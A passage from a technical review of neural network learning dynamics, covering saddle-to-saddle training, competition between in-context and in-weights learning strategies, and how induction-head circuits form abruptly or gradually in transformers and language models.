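The most complete proof of stepwise learning is for diagonal linear networks. Pesme and Flammarion described the whole path of training, including when each jump happens and where each saddle lies. Their result holds for almost any regression data, but it assumes two layers, squared loss, gradient flow and the limit where the starting weights approach zero. The wait before a jump becomes infinite in that limit, so they speed up time by a factor of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets the starting scale, which makes the jumps instantaneous.

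Their proof keeps a running total of the gradient on each coefficient. A coefficient can leave zero only when its total reaches 1 or −1, and when training starts near zero, every total begins at 0. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) adapts the method to pretrained networks. Inherited coefficients start with totals of 1 or −1, depending on their sign, so they can adjust immediately. The others start with totals of 0 and can leave zero only after their totals reach 1 or −1. Fine-tuning such a network could therefore reweight old features from the start and add new ones abruptly later.

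Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, removed the assumption that the weights start out aligned with the modes. Their networks begin with the second layer at zero and the first layer pointing in random directions at a small scale $\rho$. They assume squared loss, gradient flow, and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Training then has two phases. First the network's directions turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. This phase takes about the same time however small $\rho$ is. Then the modes emerge from the strongest down, and a mode of strength $s$ appears at about

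$$t = \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2s}$$

which matches the leading term of the wait in the one-mode equation.

In a network of fixed size, training moves from saddle to saddle during this second phase. Martin and colleagues also let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, along with the number of modes to learn. The mode strengths then fill a continuous range, and the separate steps merge into a continuous process because the network learns modes of similar strength at overlapping times. In the one-mode equation, for example, modes with strengths of 2 and 1.9 that start at 0.000001 emerge about 0.2 time units apart, but each takes more than one unit to complete.

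Small starting weights therefore produce visible steps only if the important modes also differ clearly in strength. If language contains many patterns of gradually decreasing strength, which seems plausible, the total loss could fall smoothly even though the model learned each pattern in a fairly sharp transition.

### What is proved for deep nonlinear networks

For deep networks with nonlinearities, the firmest results concern the first saddle, near zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that in the fastest direction for leaving this saddle, the deeper layers are close to rank one, which means that each passes on essentially a single pattern. (ReLU is a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero.) The first few layers can be more complicated. Training may follow a slower direction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this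 structure in every run. They conjecture that later saddles add complexity in a similar way.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first wait lasts in networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output. The wait depends on $r$, the number of layers that start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and the total depth changes it only by a constant factor. With one such layer, the wait stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With two, it grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and with three or more it grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$.

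In the linear version of their calculation, with the other constants set to 1, growing each small weight from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 0.1 time units with one small layer, 4.6 with two and 990 with three. So the modest, logarithmic waits in the worked example are specific to a product of two small layers.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that several features can leave the first saddle together. The network responds first to the part of the target that a linear fit would capture, and this part has only one direction when the network has a single output. All the features that contribute to it grow in fixed proportions, so a target with several features need not produce several steps. The proof assumes gradient flow, squared loss and some linear correlation between inputs and target. The predicted times also matched experiments on two standard image datasets, both with ordinary gradient descent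 and with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches.

None of this establishes a full sequence of steps. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied later saddles at which some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. They proved that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights settle into a direction. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind, but they could not prove that it must. They describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

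### Transformers and language models

Experiments with small transformers show steps much like those in the theory. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained single-block transformers to predict sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12. These 12 positions formed three groups of four, and the nearest group mattered most.

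At first all three heads attended to the nearest group. Then one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head attended to a different group. The team also trained models limited to the last four or eight tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model, and finally a model with access to all 12. The network kept what it had learned and added to it, even though individual heads changed which group they attended to.

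The steps were more distinct when the groups differed more in importance. A simplified version of the architecture learned in three clear stages when each group was 1.5 times as important as the next. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped more. When the groups were equally important, the model learned in only two stages, first one group and then the other two together. When all the heads started out identical, the model learned only the first pattern, since nothing could make the heads differ.

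Yüksel and colleagues saw the same sequence when they varied the starting scale and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Their proof is narrower and applies only to a simplified regression task, under gradient flow, with heads that start nearly alike.

Full-size language models differ from these settings in ways that could blur or remove the steps. Their random starting weights are not vanishingly small, so they may begin too far from the regions that Zhang and colleagues describe. The residual stream also carries information past each layer, so a signal doesn't have to pass through a long chain of layers with small weights. But the weights inside an attention head still multiply one another, which could preserve a smaller version of the same delay.

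The optimiser may matter more. Language models usually train with Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient near a saddle doesn't necessarily mean a small step. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight would move at the same constant speed. Both modes in the two-mode example would then start to rise immediately, however small $u_0$ was, and the weak mode would finish first because its weights have less far to go. Real Adam is less extreme, and in a real network each mode is spread over many weights. But the example shows that long waits and a strongest-first order don't automatically carry over from gradient flow.

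Gradient noise, which comes from using a random batch at each step, could also shorten the waits. If noise repeatedly pushes a mode up to 0.0001, the mode will escape roughly as if it had started there. Noise can also separate heads that would otherwise stay identical.

A plateau followed by a drop is therefore consistent with a language model leaving a saddle, but other processes produce the same curve. In Muşat and colleagues' small network, for example, an induction head took longer to form when prompts were longer, because the added length diluted the signal.

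## The case for gradual reweighting: mechanisms that coexist and share parts

The evidence from induction heads and saddle points mostly concerns how a mechanism first forms. The best evidence for gradual reweighting comes from training runs that continued long afterward. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data that could be predicted correctly either by in-context learning or by recalling associations stored in the weights. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as recall replaced it. The training loss fell throughout, and the pattern held across a range of model sizes and datasets.

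An ability can fade because the balance between two strategies with shared parts shifts gradually during training, not because one circuit is dismantled and another built. Singh and colleagues found such a shift in their later work on small transformers trained to label characters. They called the relationship "strategy coopetition" because the strategy that eventually dominated had also helped its competitor to emerge.

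### Four tests for two strategies

The network has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each training prompt shows two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character that the network must label. One of the first two characters always matches the query, although the image may differ because each of the 12,800 characters comes in 20 versions. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. The network can therefore copy the label of the matching character in the prompt or use the character's label stored in its weights.

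Ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two strategies because both give the right answer, so Singh and colleagues built four test sets. In the table below, training has paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and the query is X.

| Test set | What the prompt shows | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | Only copying from the prompt gives 0 |
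| In-weights learning | Two other characters with their own labels | Only unaided recall gives 24 |
| Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | Recall gives 24, with the label available in the prompt |
| Flip | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | Copying gives 25, recall gives 24 |

The network barely learned to recall labels that were missing from the prompt. Even after a much longer run, it chose the right one out of 12,800 only 0.08% of the time. But it scored 98.7% on the CIWL set, where guessing between the two labels shown would give 50%. Its final strategy was therefore a hybrid that used stored pairings to choose among the labels in the prompt.

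The Flip set shows which strategy dominates when both are present. Early in training, the network answered most Flip prompts by copying. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the share of copied answers fell below half and eventually to zero, while the other test sets showed both strategies at work. This shift took more than five times as long as all the training before it.

This is direct evidence of coexistence, which the imagined Anna Petrova series could not provide. But the Flip score only counts winning answers, so a score of 50% could mean that the strategies were evenly matched on every prompt, or that each won clearly for half of the characters.

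### Splicing layers from different checkpoints

To find out which part of the network caused the shift, Singh and colleagues combined the weights of one half of the network from one checkpoint with those of the other half from another checkpoint of the same run, then tested the hybrid without training it further.

In the first set of hybrids, layer 2 and the output weights came from the end of training, when CIWL dominated, and the remaining weights came from each earlier checkpoint in turn. Except in the flat stretch at the very start of training, these hybrids reproduced the original history. Those with an early layer 1 answered by copying from the prompt, while those with a late layer 1 used stored pairings. If changes in layer 2 had caused the shift, all the hybrids should have behaved like the final network.

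In the second set, Singh and colleagues instead fixed the input weights and layer 1 at one checkpoint and took layer 2 from later ones. The behaviour stayed almost exactly as it had been at the fixed checkpoint. The induction heads in layer 2 therefore remained in use after in-context learning faded, and the strategy changed because they received different information from layer 1.

The attention patterns suggest how one layer can serve both strategies. In both, a layer 2 head attends from the query to one of the labels and copies that label to the output. During in-context learning, layer 1 heads act as previous-token heads, attending from each label to the character before it. Later, they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not verify directly, that the heads then convert each label into a stored representation of its usual character, which the query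 can match instead.

The attention patterns also suggest why the two strategies compete. Most of the attention from a label goes either to the preceding character or to the label itself, and a head's attention weights must add up to one. As a head attends more to the label, it has less attention left for the character, so "reweighting" describes what happens inside layer 1 almost literally.

Gradual reweighting does not describe the start of the run. Hybrids with the final layer 2 failed to match the original behaviour only before the induction circuit had formed, so the important changes to layer 2 happened in that period. Singh and colleagues describe the circuit's formation as a phase change. The run therefore had a fast formation followed by a slow shift in influence, and the case for reweighting is much stronger for the slow shift.

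### Why the losing strategy appears at all

Singh and colleagues argue that in-context learning appears before CIWL, the strategy that eventually dominates, because in-context learning can use the same layer 2 and is quicker to learn.

They tested the first part of this explanation by training a network on prompts with newly shuffled labels each time, so that memorized pairings were useless. The network still went through a long plateau, even though only in-context learning could work. When they fixed layer 2 at its final weights from the ordinary run, in-context learning emerged quickly. The weights used for CIWL at the end of that run were evidently still useful for copying.

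But those weights came from a network that had once relied on in-context learning, so they might have retained traces of it. The researchers therefore trained another network on prompts where only CIWL could work, and repeated the experiment with its layer 2. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed a new network to learn in-context learning, but earlier and later weights did not. Halfway through learning CIWL, layer 2 was therefore useful for a strategy that its network had never used, though by the end it had probably become too specialised.

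Whether in-context learning emerged depended on timing. When the team switched early checkpoints from the CIWL-only run to ordinary data, in-context learning emerged and later faded, but it never emerged from late checkpoints. It also failed to emerge when the training set had only 1,600 characters with five images each, probably because CIWL developed too quickly.

Two further experiments bear on whether the circuits were already present at the start. In one, the team prevented layer 1 from attending to the previous position. In-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly its usual schedule, so it didn't need the earlier strategy to develop first. In the other, the team retrained the network from the same starting weights, but switched off the three layer 1 heads that had supported in-context learning in the original run. In-context learning still emerged, only slightly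 later, so other heads could do the same work. This counts against the idea that the circuit was largely present in the starting weights and merely gained influence.

### A loss with shared factors

Singh and colleagues then asked how little was needed to produce this history. Their model has no attention and no data, only four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which gradient descent adjusts towards target values marked with a star:

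$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ represents in-context learning, and $d \otimes b \otimes c$ represents CIWL. The shared lists $b$ and $c$ represent layer 2, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two possible roles of layer 1.

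The loss multiplies the errors of the two mechanisms, so reducing either error helps. If $\mu$ were zero, eliminating either error would bring this part of the loss to zero. With a positive $\mu$, eliminating only the in-context learning error leaves a small loss, which gives CIWL the long-run advantage. The last term represents the competition between the mechanisms and disappears only if $a$ or $d$ is zero.

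The simulations gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ 20 entries each and $d$ 160, and set both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1. Because $d$ is longer, it takes longer to learn, so in-context learning formed quickly after a plateau and CIWL grew more slowly. The competition term then drove $a$ back towards zero. The general pattern was the same across 12 random starts, although a few runs never left the plateau.

The model also produced an unplanned effect. CIWL briefly got worse when in-context learning was nearly complete, then resumed its growth. Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL test set and found a similar bump.

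Setting $\mu$ to zero made in-context learning persist in the simulations, which suggested a stronger test of the model. To produce the equivalent in a real network, the team had to remove CIWL's long-run advantage. They suspected this advantage arose because in-context learning had to match two different images of a character, while a label never varies. When they put the exact query image in the prompt, in-context learning emerged and stayed. The same change worked in 12-layer transformers with MLPs. The model therefore led to a successful intervention, although its settings had been chosen to reproduce fading.

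The shared factors also complicate the sum of mechanisms. If each list is reduced to a single number, the network's output looks roughly like this:

$$z \approx bc\,\left(a\, m_{\text{ICL}} + d\, m_{\text{CIWL}}\right)$$

The influence of in-context learning is the product $abc$, and that of CIWL is $dbc$. Growth in the shared weights $b$ or $c$ strengthens both strategies, which resembles the fast formation of layer 2. In the slow shift between strategies, one of the separate weights $a$ and $d$ grows as the other shrinks.

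Strategies don't always share parts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer with one head per layer whose learned weights are concentrated in four directions. Three together carry out in-context learning, as in Muşat and colleagues' network, and the fourth carries out recall from the weights. The two strategies competed during training even though each had its own directions. When the researchers trained only the four numbers that set the strength of each direction, the two abilities emerged much as they had in full training. It makes sense to assign each strategy its own weight in this network, but researchers would need to check whether the same is true of any other network.

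### Mixtures fitted to behaviour

Other work finds slow shifts by fitting a mixture of strategies to a network's predictions. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* fitted four algorithms at each checkpoint and found a fast change and a slow one in the same run. With 64 random sources in the training data, an algorithm that estimates a new source from pairs of symbols in the prompt suddenly became dominant. After about 1,000 steps, an algorithm that recalls sources from training began to slowly overtake it. Predictions for unfamiliar sources then got worse, as the fitted weights implied, even though the researchers had fitted those weights only on familiar sources.

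The researchers could reconstruct the training sources from MLP neurons once recall had become dominant, but not while estimation was. This suggests that the stored knowledge was still developing during the earlier phase, rather than already complete but given a low weight. The evidence is weak, since the network could have stored the information in a form that the reconstruction missed.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for the shift. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. In each case, they compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ assumes that a prompt comes from one of the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor $G$ allows for any task from the wider distribution. The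 network's prediction is then approximately

$$h = w\,M + (1-w)\,G, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the evidence so far favours memorising. It starts out negative because the memorising predictor is more complex, and rises during training because that predictor fits the training data better. With $N$ for the amount of training, $N^*$ for the point where the two predictors have equal weight, and $C$ for the complexity penalty, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can be rewritten as

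$$\eta = C\left[\left(\frac{N}{N^*}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the benefit of more data diminishes. With only three fitted parameters across the checkpoints of 11 training runs, the full model predicted the outputs very closely. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

A shift of this kind can be slow or fast. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, the memorising weight rises from 10% to 90% between $0.61N^*$ and $1.49N^*$, a long overlap. With $C = 100$ and the same $\alpha$, it does so between $0.96N^*$ and $1.04N^*$. The evidence accumulates smoothly in both cases, so even a true reweighting could look abrupt in widely spaced checkpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and found that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover.

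However, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains two mechanisms. Rearranging the mixture gives

$$w\,M + (1-w)\,G = G + w\,(M-G)$$

The left side describes memorising as replacing generalising. The right side describes the generalising predictor as staying at full strength while the network gradually adds a correction. The two sides are equal for every input and every value of $w$, so we can't distinguish these descriptions by testing outputs.

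*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives reason to take gradual reweighting seriously. It studies linear regression with models whose internal features stay fixed, so that training only changes how the models combine those features. These models cannot form new circuits, but they still learned to handle unfamiliar tasks first and then drifted towards the tasks seen in training. In one example, the error on unfamiliar tasks fell at around 100,000 to a million training samples and rose again after about 10 million.

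Their explanation treats the memorising solution as a sum of polynomial terms, which the model learns in order from simplest to most complex. The terms up to degree three happen to approximate the generalising solution, and the more complex terms pull predictions towards the training tasks. On this account, the model generalises for a while because it has only partly learned to memorise.

The same idea led to a correct prediction about transformers. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer networks on 256 tasks each and altered the statistics of the tasks while keeping their number fixed. When they removed the first feature that the complicated terms could exploit, the network kept generalising for the whole run. When they only weakened that feature, memorisation began later than usual. Their analysis covers only linear regression, and it does not account for the spliced networks, where interventions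 showed that layer 1 changed its role. But it does mean that the rise and fall of an ability is not enough to show that circuits are competing.

### Copying before suppression in language models

Researchers have found comparable shifts in language models, although these offer less control. For example, some attention heads lose influence during training as others take over, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) calls "passing the baton".

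In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked copying and translation in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on nine languages. They saved 200 checkpoints, 185 million tokens apart, and asked the model at each one to translate single words. At first, it often repeated the source word or a word from one of the examples. These copying errors plateaued at 56% of outputs between 7 billion and 15 billion tokens. During this plateau, at about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens across the two languages. Copying errors declined after the plateau for the rest of the run.

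To see whether the model could have translated earlier, the team spliced checkpoints much as Singh and colleagues had done. The team placed the middle layers of each checkpoint between the bottom and top layers of the final model. With middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. The unmodified model took longer to reach that accuracy, so its middle layers had largely developed before the improvement was visible in its answers.

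This is what gradual reweighting predicts for the period before a change in behaviour. But a splice measures what a part can do when the layers around it come from later in training, which may be more than it did at the time. The early middle layers could have had little influence on the model's own output because the surrounding layers could not yet use what they produced.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines such an imbalance most closely. It uses the same kind of task as Tigges and colleagues, in which a sentence mentions John twice and Mary once, and the model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

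All nine additional runs of that size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, showed the same dip. The dip concerns only the relative scores of the two names, and at step 2,000 the model's top choice was usually neither of them.

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for heads that caused the wrong preference. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in this model, then replaced each one's output at the last position with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. On prompts with new names and sentences, the correct name had originally scored about 0.75 below the repeated name on average, and the replacement raised its relative score by 0.80. The method also helped in models with 410 million and one billion parameters.

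To test whether these heads were copying, the researchers kept the prompt the same but replaced the information the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name with that of another name. The heads then promoted the substituted name, so copying was active and harmful at the bottom of the dip.

The model later overcomes this preference partly through a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. From the last position, that head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% by the end of training. Removing the head from the finished model cut the correct name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13. The model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts, so other parts evidently contribute to the recovery.

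The researchers also moved the finished head's weights into the early checkpoint and left every other weight unchanged. The early model then preferred the correct name on 69% of prompts, which suggests that a single mature head could undo much of the imbalance. The transplant closed 35% of the gap between the early and final scores in this model, 68% in the 410-million-parameter model, and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model. Transplanting eight random heads closed at most 11%.

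So far, this looks like two mechanisms whose influence grew at different times. Pure reweighting would also imply that the early suppressing head was just a weaker version of the later one. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by multiplying the early head's output by factors of up to 16. The model still preferred the wrong name, and accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The head had to learn a different computation, including where to attend, and the largest change in its attention happened between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

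The copying heads that harmed predictions at step 2,000 in this model later became useful, so a fixed role with a fixed strength would not describe them either. The dip is therefore stronger evidence that mechanisms overlap than that they were all present from the start.

It is unclear why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin note that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data, or altering how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

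## Smoothly learned parts that produce a sudden whole

Abrupt formation and gradual reweighting can both partly describe the same circuit. If a circuit works only when all its parts work, the parts can improve slowly with little effect on the output. The output then changes quickly once the last part is good enough.

Suppose a circuit has three parts and its influence is the product of their strengths. With each part at 20% of full strength, the circuit has 0.8% of its final influence. At 50% it has 12.5%, and at 90% it has 73%. But multiplication alone has a fairly mild effect. If the parts grew at a constant rate throughout a run, the circuit would still take about half the run to go from 10% to 90% of its final influence. The change becomes much sharper if each part also affects how fast the others can grow.

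### Three factors in one product

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model. Gradient descent adjusts three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, until their product matches a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12 \sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The stars mark target values. If we fix $b$ and $c$ at their targets, only $a$ has to change, and under gradient flow it follows

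$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\,(a^* - a), \qquad \kappa = \lVert b^*\rVert^2\,\lVert c^*\rVert^2$$

The gap between $a$ and its target shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, so the loss falls as $e^{-2\kappa t}$. This curve is steepest at the start and has no plateau.

If all three lists start near zero, training begins near a saddle point, and none of them can grow quickly until the others have grown.

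The table shows the difference when each list is a single number with a target of 1. The numbers still to be learned start at 0.01, and the others stay at 1.

| Numbers still to learn | Time when the product reaches 10% | Time when it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The rise takes about two time units in every row, but the wait before the rise increases from almost nothing to 98 units. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern with full lists. Fixing $c$ made learning faster but left a plateau and a drop, while fixing both $b$ and $c$ produced a smooth exponential curve.

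### Clamping an induction circuit

The team then looked for this pattern in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using character-labelling prompts like those in their later work on strategy coopetition. Here the labels were random in every prompt, so the network could succeed only by copying. It first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

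To find the parts behind this change, the researchers used clamping, which holds chosen activations fixed throughout training. For example, they could make an attention head attend to the right token from the first step, then see how the network learned the rest. Fixing weights would have been less reliable, because different networks can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When the researchers froze the first layer of a finished network and trained a new second layer on top, learning was much faster if both layers came from the same random initialization.

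The main experiments used one active head in layer 2:

| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one layer 1 head | Most of the circuit | Similar phase change |
| The whole layer 1 computation | Matching and copying | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
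| The match operation, including layer 1's role in it | Copying | Smooth exponential curve |
| The copy operation | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and the copy operation | Matching | Closer to an exponential curve |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change: the layer 1 computation, matching and copying. These are the three steps of an induction head, and they correspond closely to the three quantities that grew in Muşat and colleagues' simplified network. Earlier explanations emphasised the first two and tended to treat copying as easy.

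The reduction to 75,000 iterations may slightly overstate the importance of layer 1. To supply that layer's computation, the researchers separated information that an ordinary network would have to store together, and this made the remaining task somewhat easier.

Another experiment showed that a part can help before it is complete. The team clamped the layer 2 head so that it attended more, but imperfectly, to the correct label than to the wrong one. The network still learned to copy without the usual plateau, but more slowly. The plateau returned as the head's preference for the correct label approached zero.

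The three parts also help explain how the data affect timing. Adding more characters or more labels delayed the full phase change. Extra characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching. When the researchers supplied only layer 1, adding either one slowed the rest of the circuit, so the two causes were hard to tell apart. The main clamping results held across five random starts, though in some runs the full network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

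But the parts aren't always learned smoothly. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and supplied a perfect match to each one, the measured quality of copying still jumped. Clamping therefore shows that a network can learn copying smoothly if matching already works, but it doesn't imply that all three parts will improve smoothly across ordinary checkpoints.

Some parts do seem to grow during an ordinary plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and add neighbouring pairs, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. The plateau disappeared when they started a new network with the trained embeddings and attention weights. A long plateau remained when they instead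 supplied the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings and output layer. In this network, learning where to attend evidently took up most of the plateau.

### Does partial progress survive?

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes that partial progress does not accumulate. On this account, all the missing parts of a circuit must line up by chance within the same short window, and a near miss leaves nothing behind. Dong calls the process driven nucleation, by analogy with crystals, which start to grow only when enough molecules happen to come together. The rate at which a circuit forms is

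$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

Here $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as uncommitted attention heads, and $\nu$ is how often an attempt occurs. The drive $\sigma(c)$ increases with $c$, the share of training data that rewards the ability. $K$ is the number of parts that must align, $\beta$ sets how much each extra part hinders formation, and $D$ is the rate at which partial or finished circuits break down.

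A parity task shows how partial progress could fail to improve accuracy. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1. A network that has found two of those bits still can't do better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

Dong varied the number of heads and the drive to test this account against sequential assembly, in which parts form one after another and stay in place. The networks had to predict tokens that were sums of several earlier tokens. If formation is a rare chance event, doubling the heads should roughly double its rate. Dong argues that under sequential assembly, the slowest step determines how long formation takes, and the number of heads should matter most when the drive is high. The results showed the opposite pattern. Doubling the heads cut the time to formation to about 42% in the hardest condition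 but made almost no difference where the circuit formed easily.

This is evidence against a particular kind of sequential assembly, but it doesn't show that several parts aligned at once. In the hardest condition, the task nominally required adding three tokens, but Dong found that the networks had learned a shortcut. If $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, and two neighbouring tokens both follow the rule, then

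$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-4}$$

so the network needs to attend to only two earlier tokens. Dong withdrew these runs as measurements of a three-part circuit but kept the conclusion about heads.

More heads can also speed up learning when parts develop together. Singh and colleagues found that networks with all eight layer 2 heads went through the phase change earlier than networks with only one. The clamping account involves neither sequential assembly nor a single lucky alignment, so ruling out sequential assembly doesn't establish that a lucky alignment caused the change.

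Dong also removed individual heads from Pythia models, mostly soon after an ability appeared. In 32 cases that could distinguish the hypotheses, removing one part left a median of 17% of the ability. If each part had contributed separately, 50% to 83% would have remained. Removing a random other head had no effect. This supports the claim that the finished circuits needed all their parts, although Dong counted a head as a part only if the ability depended on it. We can infer little from this about how the circuits formed, because a product of three smoothly learned factors would also fall to zero if one factor did.

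The waiting times are better evidence for chance. Dong trained 60 networks with different random seeds in each condition. The networks learned easy tasks at almost the same time, but on the hardest tasks the waits were close to memoryless, meaning a network that had already waited a long time was no more likely to succeed in the next step. But different starting weights may explain some of this variation.

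In Dong's account, parts that are already built shorten the wait for the full circuit. In parity tasks, a five-part circuit with two parts already built took about as long to finish as a three-part circuit starting from nothing. The median waits were 5,412 and 4,550 steps, respectively, though both estimates were uncertain.

The clamping and nucleation accounts have more in common than this suggests. In Dong's mathematical model, too, the pull on each part depends on the product of the others. The main difference is that other training data pull the same heads towards competing uses. We can add this competition to the toy model with three equal numbers:

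$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2(1-w^3) - rw$$

where $w$ is the strength of each part and $r$ is the strength of the competition. With $r = 0.05$, parts that start at 0.06 grow, while parts that start at 0.04 shrink. Below the threshold, small gains fade and only a chance push can start the circuit. Without competition, even tiny gains would build on one another.

Whether partial progress survives may therefore vary from task to task, and it may also depend on batch size. Dong cites earlier work on parity by Barak and colleagues, in which training with very large batches makes steady hidden progress, while chance matters more with small batches.

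### Parts with uses of their own

Training can reinforce a part that is useful before the whole circuit works. Dong accepts that such parts form early and applies the rule against partial progress only to the final, slowest step. In language models, the nucleation account could therefore leave out much of a circuit's development.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, found an early part of this kind in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked binding, which links a token to its predecessor, separately from matching and from transport of the matched value to the output. Binding became usable while matching was still weak. The top-ranked heads kept changing, and none from an early scan were still at the top when training ended. The function could therefore persist as the heads performing it changed, as Tigges and colleagues also found.

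Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the same examples in different orders. It predicted slightly better when examples that combined binding and matching came before examples chosen for matching than when the order was reversed. This would make sense if the model kept what it had learned about binding, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than half a percent, and each order was run only once.

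Networks can also form several working circuits before the final one. In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), small two-layer transformers learned three tasks, each of which labeled the same 64 items differently. Each prompt showed four items with their labels under one task, followed by another item for the network to label. The network could not copy the answer from the prompt, so it had to work out which task applied.

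Networks with one head per layer went through three phases, each with its own attention pattern:

| Phase | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item in question | 30–40% |
| 2 | That item and the labels in the prompt | About 75% |
| 3 | That item and the full item–label pairs | 100% |

The second circuit can help even though it ignores which label belongs to which item. In a simplified version with two tasks and a different label for every item, the item in question has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the prompt, the other must be correct. With $K$ items, this strategy has an expected accuracy of

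$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79% with eight items and 56% with 32. The networks came very close to these values. In the three-task version, networks with 128 or 256 items showed no separate second phase, probably because the intermediate strategy offered too little benefit. So the data partly determine whether a circuit appears in visible stages or in one jump.

The jumps in accuracy also depended on the architecture, and were less apparent with two heads per layer. One head continued to use only the item in question, while the other developed a pattern resembling the final circuit. The second head's attention still shifted markedly at around 30,000 steps. In the single-head networks, one circuit may therefore have clearly replaced another partly because there wasn't room for both. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar changes could occur in language models even when the loss curve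 is smooth, but their own evidence comes from two-layer networks.

### Restarting from the plateau

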